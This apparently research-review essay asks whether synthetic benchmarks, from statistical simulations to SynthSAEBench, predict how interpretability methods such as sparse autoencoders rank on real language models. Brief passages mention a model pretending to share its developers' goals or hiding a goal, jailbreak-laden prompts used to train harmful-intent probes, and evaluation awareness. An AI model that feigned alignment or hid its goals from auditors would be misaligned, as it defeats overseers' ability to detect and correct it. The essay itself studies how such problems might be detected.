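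The simulation, repeated 1,000 times on each of 1,000 sampled datasets, picked the better method for only 19 of the datasets. When the extra variation was removed from the original data, which made regression the better method, it picked correctly for 976. The simulation picked regression almost every time, whichever method was better, so more repetitions would not have helped.

F1 scores on SynthSAEBench barely change between training runs, so Monte Carlo error is not a serious problem there. But this consistency is evidence only about Monte Carlo error.

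### Whether realism solves the problem

An obvious remedy is to make the simulated data more realistic. In fully artificial data, researchers choose every distribution and its parameters. A more realistic method is to choose the form of the distributions but estimate their parameters from a real dataset. In a plasmode simulation, researchers take real records, such as patients' ages and diagnoses, and simulate only part of the data, usually the outcome.

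*Statistical Plasmode Simulations* (Schreck, Saadati and colleagues, 2023) compares fully specified simulations with plasmodes, which are built from real data. Plasmodes preserve relationships between variables that researchers might not have thought to include, but they can't go beyond their dataset, whereas artificial data can cover rare or extreme situations. Researchers also still choose the formula that produces the outcome. That formula contains the answer the methods have to find, so the most important part of the test remains artificial.

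Interpretability benchmarks vary in realism in much the same way. SynthSAEBench is almost fully artificial, although its builders matched the typical length of its activation vectors to that of vectors in one layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. A model organism is closer to a plasmode, because researchers plant the behaviour in a real language model.

Using more real data can make a comparison less fair. In one common plasmode design, researchers resample each patient's characteristics and treatment together and simulate only the outcome. Each patient therefore always has the same treatment, but some estimators rely on every patient having some chance of either treatment. *A cautionary note for plasmode simulation studies* (Shaw, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) compared this design with one that also simulates the treatment, using 100,000 repetitions per scenario. In a scenario with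 a continuous outcome, two sound estimators that use the probability of treatment looked at least about ten times as biased under the first design. The distortion persisted with 10,000 patients. Estimators that rely on a correct model of the outcome were largely unaffected, so the choice of design could change how the estimators rank.

Software errors can have similar effects. In *When bad adjustment looks good*, Karim (2026) examined a plasmode package that, without warning, usually gave a simulated patient another patient's probability of treatment. In one test, this error removed nearly all the confounding. Karim had deliberately left half the patient characteristics out of two estimators, but they looked as good as the correct ones. The size of the bias differed by only 0.002 across the four estimators that adjusted for confounding, compared with 0.111 after Karim corrected the error.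 If a simulation leaves out the difficulty that the methods are supposed to handle, it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

Biologists have examined the realism of simulated data more systematically. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures gene activity in individual cells, and developers of analysis tools often test them on simulated cells. *The shaky foundations of simulating single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Crowell, Morillo Leonardo and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the simulators themselves, because benchmark results can transfer to real data only if the simulated data are good enough. *A benchmark study of simulation methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Cao, Yang and Yang, 2021) had already compared 12 simulators against 35 real datasets. It found that the simulators differed in quality and that some properties of the data were harder to reproduce than others.

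A simulator can be realistic in one respect and unrealistic in another, but it needs to reproduce the properties that affect how methods rank. Biologists can compare simulated cells with real ones. Builders of SAE benchmarks can compare simulated activations with real ones, but they can't do the same for features.

### A direct test of realistic simulations

Advani and colleagues also tested whether realistic simulations pick the right estimator on real data. They used the National Supported Work programme, a 1970s US work-experience scheme that chose participants at random from eligible applicants. Random selection removes confounding, so the $1,794 difference in average earnings between participants and the applicants who weren't chosen is a trustworthy estimate of the programme's effect.

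The researchers then replaced the randomised control group with people from a general population survey, which reintroduced confounding. They drew 1,000 samples from these data, each with 100 participants and 1,900 people from the survey, and applied seven estimators to each sample. Since they knew the experimental result, they could work out the estimators' true ranking.

For every sample, they also ran two kinds of simulation, 1,000 times each. The placebo design uses a model of who joins the programme to label some non-participants as treated. These people received no treatment, so the correct estimate is zero. The structured design fits distributions to the sample and generates new people from them. For comparison, the researchers included the bootstrap, which redraws records from the sample at random and needs fewer design choices.

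The table shows how well each procedure reproduced the true ranking. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of estimators in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so it runs from −1 to +1, like Spearman's correlation.

| Procedure | τ for bias | τ for mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo simulation | −0.21 | 0.60 |
| Structured simulation | −0.37 | 0.64 |
| Bootstrap | 0.02 | 0.83 |
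| Random ranking | 0 | 0 |

For bias, both simulations did worse than a random ranking. The estimators chosen using them had, on average, more than 30 times the bias of the best one, compared with about 13 times for a random pick. The simulations did far better on mean squared error, because in these data that error depends mostly on variance, which they reproduced well, though the bootstrap was more accurate than either simulation on this measure.

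The $1,794 is itself an estimate, so the researchers repeated the test with members of the original control group in place of the participants, which made the true effect exactly zero. The simulations' τ for bias was again negative, at −0.27 and −0.47. In a third version, they constructed the data so that the estimators had all the information needed to remove the confounding. The simulations then did about as well as chance on bias and slightly better than the bootstrap on mean squared error.

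This is probably the most relevant evidence from statistics, because Advani and colleagues directly measured whether rankings transfer. The rankings for mean squared error transferred fairly well, so the study doesn't justify rejecting simulation altogether. But it shows that transfer can depend on the score, even with the same simulated data and the same methods. An SAE benchmark could similarly predict which architectures reconstruct real activations best without predicting which have the best latents.

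### Benchmarks that help some methods by accident

Causal discovery algorithms take measurements of several variables and try to work out which ones affect which. Researchers usually test them by drawing a random graph of causes and effects, making each variable a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and checking whether the algorithm recovers the graph. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that this recipe gives away much of the answer. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph of causes and effects with no loops.)

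Suppose A affects B and B affects C, each with a weight of 1.5, and A and the noise added to B and C each have a variance of 1. The variance of B is then 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25, and the variance of C is 1.5² × 3.25 + 1, or about 8.3. Variance increases along the chain, so sorting the variables by variance gives the correct causal order.

Reisach and colleagues measured how often variance reveals causal order by calculating the share of causal paths on which the cause has a lower variance than the effect. The average was above 0.94 with simulation settings like those researchers commonly use, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. They then wrote a simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance and uses regression to decide which earlier variables affect each later one. It matched the performance of NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading families of causal discovery algorithms.

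When the researchers rescaled all variables to the same variance, the results of NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM went from excellent to poor. In a real dataset on protein signalling, sorting by variance would hardly have helped, since the share was only 0.57, and the algorithms didn't show the consistent performance pattern seen in the simulations. The variance of a real measurement also depends on its units. Converting a length from metres to centimetres multiplies its variance by 10,000 without changing what causes what.

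Rescaling the simulated data doesn't completely remove the problem. Along a simple chain, correlations between neighbouring variables still tend to increase in the causal direction, and a rule that uses this pattern to infer the direction beats chance. The pattern arises when researchers draw the weights independently at random, which looks like a neutral choice, so a benchmark can favour certain methods even if nobody intended it to.

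The IHDP benchmark, named after the Infant Health and Development Program, shows that real data in the generator don't prevent this. It tests methods that estimate how the effect of a treatment varies from person to person, using the real characteristics of 747 premature infants and simulated outcomes. Neural networks had beaten a method called causal forest by a wide margin on it, and Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, investigated why. (CATE stands for conditional average treatment effect, the average effect for people with given characteristics.)

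The benchmark calculates an infant's expected outcome with these formulas:

without treatment: μ₀ = exp((x + A)β)

with treatment: μ₁ = xβ − ω

Here *x* is the infant's characteristics, β is a set of random weights, and A and ω are constants. The treatment effect is μ₁ − μ₀. A causal forest estimates this difference directly, which works well when the difference is simpler than the outcomes, but in this benchmark the difference still contains the exponential. The neural networks predict the two outcomes separately and subtract one from the other. They are also more accurate where the exponential is steepest, because a forest averages over similar infants.

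Curth and van der Schaar then changed one formula, adding μ₀ to the outcome with treatment. Subtracting one outcome from the other now cancels the exponential, so the effect becomes a linear function, xβ − ω. Causal forest now performed best throughout, and almost all the other conclusions about which methods were better also reversed, even though the infants' characteristics were the same in both versions. There was little reason to prefer the original formula, since its author hadn't designed it to imitate a realistic outcome.

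How researchers averaged the scores also contributed to the networks' advantage. The benchmark contains 100 simulated datasets, and the standard deviation of the true effects ranges from 0.04 in one to 51.51 in another. A few datasets with very large effects therefore dominate a plain average of the errors. On datasets with little variation, the forests did better than the networks.

Good results on simulated outcomes also don't guarantee that these methods are useful on real ones. *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?* (2024) reports a later benchmark of 16 such methods on 12 datasets that didn't rely on simulated effects. In 62% of cases, the estimates had larger errors than a prediction of no effect for anyone.

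### When a ranking transfers

A simple model from the design of experiments describes what went wrong in these cases. It splits the score of method *m* in setting *s* into four parts:

score(m, s) = method(m) + setting(s) + interaction(m, s) + noise

The method effect is how good the method is on average across settings. The setting effect is how easy the setting is for all methods. The interaction is the extra advantage or disadvantage that a particular method has in a particular setting, and the noise includes Monte Carlo error. For two methods A and B in the same setting, the difference in scores is

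score(A, s) − score(B, s) = [method(A) − method(B)] + [interaction(A, s) − interaction(B, s)] + noise

The setting effect cancels out when methods are compared in the same setting, so a benchmark can be far easier than a real model and still rank methods correctly. Repeating the measurements averages out the noise. The ranking then transfers if the interactions between method and setting are small compared with the differences between the method effects.

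In the invented example below, methods A, B and C have method effects of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. The synthetic benchmark adds 0.10 to every score, and the real model subtracts 0.10. The interaction raises A's score and lowers C's on the benchmark, and does the opposite on the real model. The size of this effect is 0.02 in the columns marked "small" and 0.12 in those marked "large".

| Method | Synthetic, small | Real, small | Synthetic, large | Real, large |
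|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The order on the real model matches the benchmark's when the interaction is small (rank correlation +1) and reverses when it is large (−1). Someone who sees only the benchmark can't tell which case they are in, because the order there is A, B, C in both. The large interaction also widens the gaps in the benchmark, which might make its ranking look more trustworthy.

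On SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs have an F1 score 0.147 higher than BatchTopK SAEs. This gap is far larger than the noise, but we can't tell from the benchmark alone how much it would change on a real model. If it shifted against Matryoshka by more than 0.147, BatchTopK would score higher.

### What statisticians still use simulations for

Researchers often investigate a benchmark because its results look suspicious, so these failures aren't a random sample of simulation studies. They show that large interactions occur, but not how common they are.

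Morris and colleagues defend even unrealistic simulations. Some studies only need to show that a method can work. Others test when and how methods fail, and extreme settings are useful for that. Reisach and colleagues and Curth and van der Schaar both used simulation this way. They could explain why certain algorithms outperformed others only because they could change the generator and observe the effect.

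This defence treats simulation as a way to learn which conditions suit which method. This requires varying the conditions, and Morris and colleagues recommend varying several together where possible. Changing one setting at a time from a standard configuration can miss effects that appear only in combination. Advani and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers test how sensitive each estimator is to things like sample size and uneven variation, and they see little support for the claim that simulations based on real data are more informative than artificial ones.

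A researcher choosing a method for a real problem must then know which conditions hold there. An economist knows the sample size and can estimate whether participants' earnings vary more than other people's. An interpretability researcher would need to know how many features a language model has, how much they overlap and how they depend on each other. The defence is therefore weaker for SAE benchmarks than for most simulations in statistics.

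### SynthSAEBench under the same scheme

SynthSAEBench is designed to compare SAE architectures. It evaluates them against the true feature directions and firings, mainly using F1 for detecting features and MCC for matching their directions. The methods it compares include training choices as well as architectures. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned some settings of the JumpReLU SAEs for the synthetic data and gave the Matryoshka SAEs a modified training objective that improved their results.

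The table lists the main properties of the data-generating process, which SAEs assume them, and whether anyone can measure them on a real model.

| Property | Value in the benchmark | SAEs that assume it | Measurable on a real model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature is one direction | Always true | All | Only for some concepts |
| Few features are active at once | About 34 of 16,384 | All | No |
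| Specific features depend on general ones | 128 family trees | Matryoshka, and Matching Pursuit in another form | No |
| Number of features | 16,384 | None | No |
| Overlap with the nearest feature | Cosine similarity of about 0.15 | None | No |
| Variation in a feature's firing strength | Standard deviation of about 0.5 | None | No |
| Length of activation vectors | 28 on average | None | Yes |

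All the SAEs assume linear directions and sparsity, so these properties mostly add to the setting effect. They may raise every SAE's score without changing the ranking, but they could give SAEs an unfair advantage over methods that don't make these assumptions.

The family trees are a more likely source of interaction, because they suit some architectures better than others. The trees contain 128 features in the first generation, 512 in the second and 2,048 in the third, and the first three groups of latents in the Matryoshka SAEs have the same sizes. This may be a coincidence, and the correspondence isn't exact, because each group of latents includes the previous ones. But it could give the Matryoshka SAEs an advantage that they wouldn't have on a language model.

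Chanin and Garriga-Alonso partly addressed this concern by testing deeper trees, up to six levels below the root, in which each feature has two children instead of four. Matryoshka still had the best F1 and MCC, so its lead doesn't seem to require matching group sizes, although there were still 128 trees.

They also varied the overlap between features, the strength and pattern of their correlations, how often they fire, and how much their strength varies. They report that the overall pattern of results was stable, with Matryoshka best on latent quality and Matching Pursuit best on reconstruction. This is evidence against the broadest version of the sceptics' claim, because a ranking that reflected one arbitrary setting should have changed when that setting did.

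The top-scoring architecture did change in one experiment. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave all features the same standard deviation of firing strength and raised it from 0.5 to as much as 10, which is about twice the average strength. The standard L1 SAE, which has the lowest MCC in the main results, had the highest MCC of all the architectures when the variation was large. They say they don't know why. With the deeper trees, the L1 SAE did poorly on every measure. A standard deviation of 10 may be unrealistic, but nobody knows what a realistic value would be.

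Apart from the overlap and the deeper trees, these experiments mostly made small changes to the standard configuration, one property at a time. They can't show whether the ranking would hold if, say, firing strengths varied widely and the trees were also deep. In every version, features were still fixed directions and activations were still sparse sums of them, as all the architectures assume. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add features that lie on curved surfaces, which no single direction can represent. Adding them would test whether the ranking depends on that shared assumption.

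## The case for testing directly on real models

Some researchers want to test interpretability methods directly on real language models, which avoids the assumptions built into a synthetic data generator. They would try a method on a task with a checkable outcome and compare it with the simplest alternative that might do the same job. If the method can't beat that alternative, they see little reason to care how well it does on artificial data.

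Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for testing SAEs directly on real models in March 2025. They doubt that current SAEs find a model's true concepts, and aren't sure that such concepts exist. But even a rough picture of a model could be valuable if it showed, for example, that the model was only pretending to share its developers' goals. Nobody can test SAEs on that yet, so they looked for a smaller task. They reasoned that if SAEs are ever going to help with such ambitious problems, SAEs should already make something possible that wasn't easy before. They wanted a task that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability, so that success wouldn't depend on whether an explanation sounded convincing.

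### How SAEBench scores an SAE

SAEBench goes part of the way. Its eight metrics all use activations from real models, though several of them measure properties of the SAE and not its usefulness:

- Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Replacing the activation with zeros would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction 1.
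- Automated interpretability measures how well a language model can predict when a latent will fire, using a description it has written of that latent.
- Sparse probing measures how accurately a probe detects a labelled concept, such as sentiment, from one latent or a handful.
- Feature absorption measures how often the main latents for a simple property, such as "starts with S", miss cases that other latents have taken over.
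- RAVEL measures whether editing latents can change one fact and leave related facts alone, for instance moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French.
- Unlearning measures whether suppressing certain latents makes the model worse at hazardous biology but not at other subjects.
- Spurious correlation removal measures whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender.
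- Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting the latents for one category harms the probe for that category only.

These scores mainly rank SAEs against each other. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several tasks, so the top-ranked architecture could still be a poor choice for an auditor. The ranking can also depend on which real model is tested. Matryoshka's advantage at removing spurious correlations in Gemma-2-2B didn't appear in the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents concepts like professions only weakly.

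### Whether SAEs make better probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with methods that don't use them on the practical task of training probes. They chose conditions where they expected SAEs to have an advantage, including scarce or unreliable labelled data. An ordinary probe can fit accidental patterns in such data, while a probe restricted to a few SAE latents might be less likely to.

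They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and recorded Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. For each SAE probe, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, trained on the raw activations.

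Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher choosing among available methods. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on unseen test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. This is a fairer test than training many SAE probes and reporting the one with the best test score, because a real user couldn't know in advance which probe that would be.

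With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the problem harder in four ways:

- They cut the training set to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They tested probes on altered text for eight datasets, for example by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

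Adding SAE probes did not improve average performance at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance. With flipped labels or altered text, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average in both cases.

The researchers scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5. One failure was easy to explain. A latent that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded to the English phrase rather than the concept.

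Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes that read every token of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested such probes on 60 datasets, they beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that read only the last token. But when the baseline could also read every token, the SAE probes won only 8.7% of the time, so much of their apparent benefit had come from seeing more of the text.

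The study is less useful for choosing between SAEs. Probes built from eight SAE architectures, released between October 2023 and December 2024, improved slightly with newer designs, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. A practical task can show that SAEs as a group do worse than a simple probe without being sensitive enough to rank them.

### Detecting and steering concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested a wider range of methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. They took 500 concepts from machine-written labels of SAE latents, so every concept had a supposedly matching latent. In the detection task, methods had to recognise passages containing a concept. In the steering task, they had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary requests.

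A language model judged each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (*a*), whether it addressed the request (*b*) and whether it was fluent (*c*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

The score is 0 if any of the three is 0, so a model that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question gets a 0.

The table gives averages over two layers in each model. Difference-in-means takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' method, which trains one direction for both tasks. LoRA is a form of finetuning that takes little compute.

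| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Asking the model to include the concept worked far better than any method that edits activations. SAEs also did badly at detection, largely because their latents were poorly labelled. When Wu and colleagues chose the latent using labelled examples instead of its machine-written description, the AUC rose to 0.917, which is hardly better than the score of a classifier that counts words and doesn't use the model.

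The word counts did so well partly because GPT-4o-mini wrote the AxBench passages that contain each concept, and its writing has statistical quirks that a classifier can exploit. AxBench uses real models, but its detection task resembles a synthetic benchmark in that the passages were generated to contain known concepts.

Detection and steering also produce quite different rankings. Across the nine methods that Wu and colleagues tested on both tasks, the rank correlation is only about 0.33. The linear probe came second at detection and eighth at steering, on the same models and concepts. An auditor who wants to detect something would therefore learn little from a steering benchmark, even one run on a real model.

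*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) has since reported that SAEs can come close to LoRA on AxBench if a supervised pipeline selects and labels the latents. This would put them well ahead of difference-in-means, and it supports the original paper's caveat that poor labels partly explained the SAEs' weak results. But LoRA itself scored well below prompting, and supervision removes part of the appeal of SAEs, which was that they needed no labels. The new result shows that AxBench underestimated SAEs, though it doesn't establish that they are the best way to steer a model.

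### Why Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority

Smith and colleagues chose a task closer to safety work, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on a mix of harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's safety training. For the main test, they used different datasets and jailbreaks that the probes had never seen.

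An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on this unfamiliar data. A single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data well. A combination of about 20 latents fit it well but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar data. Finetuning the SAEs on chat conversations closed about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions also lost accuracy, which suggests the SAEs were discarding relevant information.

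The team decided to give basic SAE research lower priority. Its members said their own result wouldn't have been enough to justify this, but Kantamneni and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and others had found much the same on other tasks. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat the baselines. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. SAE latents had helped them notice that only their harmless examples contained questions, a shortcut that any probe could have learned. They removed such shortcuts before comparing the methods, so SAEs contributed to the linear probe's excellent score.

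In late 2025 the same team extended this approach to the rest of its work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are checkable tasks that stand in for a safety goal. It advises researchers to try prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning first, and to turn to complicated methods only if those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites as an example Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

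### Whether checkable tasks miss the point

Critics reply that tasks with checkable answers often don't need interpretability. Researchers need labelled examples to score a detector of harmful intent, and they can use such examples to train a probe. SAEs are supposed to reveal things that nobody thought to label. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that when methods must compete with baselines that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives is "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding". A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be useful.

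This is a good reason to keep funding research without an obvious use, but a much weaker reason for an auditor to rely on a method today. Researchers can also test discovery directly, by checking whether a method turns up something they didn't know. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that separated human from AI-written text fairly well in one dataset, yet fired mainly on punctuation. This led them to a flaw in the data, which was that the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. But they could have found the flaw without an SAE, because an ordinary probe run over 2.8 million tokens of other text also responded most strongly to punctuation. This is only one dataset, and SAEs may do better at finding subtler patterns, but their defenders need to show this.

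A second objection is that a method can succeed at a task while its explanation is wrong. One latent in the probing study detected Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A monitor built on this latent would work, but anyone who read the label would misunderstand what it was monitoring. Accuracy may be enough for a filter that blocks harmful requests, but not for an auditor who wants to conclude from the latents that a model has no hidden goal.

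A method's failure on a downstream test is also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues became unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on their task, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses. A downstream test measures whether a method is useful for a particular job, and only indirectly whether it has described the model correctly.

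### When a real model gives a meaningless score

Metrics that try to measure the quality of explanations directly also have problems. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies that had learned little or nothing. In some copies, they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout or everywhere except the layers that convert tokens to and from vectors. Another copy was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

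For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of what made the latent fire. It then used the explanation to judge whether passages had the right tokens highlighted. Explanations for the trained and random models got similar scores, while those for the control scored much lower. Papernotes' summary of the study gives the AUC for the largest model as 0.79 when trained, 0.87 to 0.88 for the three random versions and 0.50 for the control. If those figures are right, explanations for the random versions, which had learned nothing from text, scored higher than those for the trained model.

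The likely reason is that text has structure before any network processes it. Suppose an input *x* is a sum of a few feature directions, written x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of *z* are zero. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

A random linear layer changes the directions that represent features, but the same few features stay active. The layer can therefore preserve sparse structure that was already in its input. Real layers aren't purely linear, but Heap and colleagues found similar behaviour in small, nonlinear random networks. In the untrained version of Pythia-6.9B, for example, one latent fired on the word "trainers". Such a latent is easy to explain, but the explanation describes the text rather than anything the model learned.

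Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the models. For each latent, let pₜ be the share of its activation that falls on token *t* in the examples where it fires most strongly, and compute the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

H is 0 for a latent that fires on a single token and higher for one that responds to many. It rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the latents were becoming more abstract, but stayed low in random models. The researchers conclude that a high average interpretability score isn't evidence that SAEs learn something from trained models, though they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from them.

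The score may also fail to separate good SAEs from bad ones. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with very few latents were clearly worse at reconstruction but got similar interpretability scores. This counts against one of SAEBench's eight metrics and strengthens the case for baselines, since nobody would have noticed the problem without a random network for comparison.

### Where the two approaches agree

People who build synthetic benchmarks also want tests on real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, for example, want them for any architecture that looks promising on SynthSAEBench. Kantamneni and colleagues would like to see probing experiments on board-game models, where researchers could find out whether even the correct features help a probe.

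The two approaches differ more over what to do with a method that does badly on artificial data. Someone who cares only about usefulness would still try it on a language model if the trial took little effort. The approaches also differ on what to do when tests on real models can't separate two methods. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider current SAE benchmarks on language models too noisy to detect improvements in architecture, and propose synthetic data as the more precise test.

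## Whether synthetic and real-model rankings of sparse autoencoders agree

A synthetic ranking of SAE architectures can only transfer to real models if it is reasonably stable across synthetic tests. SynthSAEBench ranks Matryoshka SAEs first for latent quality. In another test on synthetic data, Matryoshka does about as badly as BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and all three score far below an older architecture that SynthSAEBench doesn't include.

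### A test that TopK wins

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has found the right features. They drew 3,200 feature directions at random in 100 dimensions. Each feature fired independently, with about 20 firing per sample on average. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and set it to use 20 at a time, to match the number of true features and their average sparsity.

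TopK, the older architecture, keeps the *k* strongest latents for every sample. BatchTopK lets the number vary between samples, as long as the average is *k*. Korznikov and colleagues compared both with JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

In the simpler version of the test, every feature fires in 0.625% of samples. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also found almost none, although all three explained about 67% of the variance. In the more realistic version, the most common features fire in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about one in 300,000. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the other three recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so their reconstruction scores did not reflect the difference in recovery. Nearly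 all the features they found were common ones.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves training fewer other ways to reconstruct the activation. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. A fixed limit also doesn't match their data, because the features fire independently and the number active therefore varies between samples, usually from about 16 to 24. Unlike TopK, BatchTopK can adapt to this variation, so someone who knew only the generator's assumptions might well have predicted the opposite result.

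TopK's advantage may also depend on choosing a suitable *k*. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares TopK with standard L1 SAEs on a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. With about four active latents, TopK recovered all 22, while L1 recovered 77% of them. With 13 active latents, TopK recovered only 11%, even though its reconstruction error was more than 30 times lower.

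### Two generators side by side

The table compares Korznikov and colleagues' generator with SynthSAEBench. The overlap of 0.36 comes from applying Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's formula for random directions to 3,200 features in 100 dimensions.

| | Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 |
| Cosine similarity to nearest feature | About 0.36 | About 0.15 |
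| Features active per sample | About 20 | About 34 |
| Firing rates | All equal, or long-tailed up to 6% | Long-tailed, 0.05% to 40% |
| Links between features | None | Weak correlations and 128 family trees |
| Latents in each SAE | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Architectures in both | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka |
| Other architectures | TopK | Standard L1, Matching Pursuit |
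| Main score | Share of features recovered | F1 and MCC |
| Winner | TopK | Matryoshka |

The benchmarks may have different winners only because each tests architectures that the other lacks. TopK might also have won on SynthSAEBench had it been included. Only the three shared architectures can be compared directly, and their scores in Korznikov and colleagues' test are so low and close together that their order means little. Still, Matryoshka has a large lead in F1 on SynthSAEBench and no similar lead in the other test.

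Feature hierarchy is an obvious possible reason, since Matryoshka SAEs handle a problem that doesn't arise when features are independent. The number of latents may also matter. An SAE with one latent per feature could in principle learn every feature, but one with a quarter as many must leave most of them out or blend them together. An architecture that handles this compromise well would have an advantage only when there are too few latents.

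Korznikov and colleagues argue that their test is easy because its features are independent, so a more realistic test would only be harder. Adding correlations would make it harder, but their test is already harder than SynthSAEBench in other ways. Its features overlap more than twice as much, and about 20 are active in 100 dimensions, compared with 34 in 768. Because neither benchmark is harder in every way, the three architectures that fail almost completely in the simpler version of Korznikov and colleagues' test can still reach an MCC of 0.75 or more on SynthSAEBench.

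### The same data, a different ranking

Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four architectures on SynthSAEBench, so the generators do not differ in this comparison. They scored each architecture by mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), which averages each true feature's similarity to its closest latent. The table lists these scores next to the MCC that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report.

| Architecture | MMCS, 20 active latents | MMCS, 100 active latents | MCC, 25 active latents |
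|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | Not tested |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.753 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.757 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.793 |

The two teams ranked the shared architectures in opposite orders. JumpReLU and BatchTopK are nearly tied in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results, so their swap is unimportant, but Matryoshka ranks first in one list and last in the other. Both teams used the same data, so the difference must come from how they trained or scored the SAEs.

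A difference in training might explain Matryoshka's low scores. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their own experiment, so their Matryoshka SAEs lacked Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's modified training objective. That change mattered most when few latents were active, so its absence might explain the low score with 20 active latents better than the low score with 100.

The scores also measure different things. MCC averages over matched pairs, so when an SAE has 4,096 latents, the 12,288 unmatched features don't lower its score. If MMCS averages over all 16,384 features, every missing feature lowers it, and TopK's 0.825 would be practically impossible with 4,096 latents, because one latent can't point in nearly the same direction as four nearly orthogonal features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore probably used wider SAEs than the benchmark recommends. TopK may be the better choice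 when there are enough latents for all the features, and Matryoshka when there aren't.

Raising *k* to 100 also helped TopK on SynthSAEBench, even though that is about three times the number of features that fire at once. In the toy network, extra active latents ruined TopK's performance. A rule for choosing *k* based on one synthetic benchmark would therefore have worked poorly on the other.

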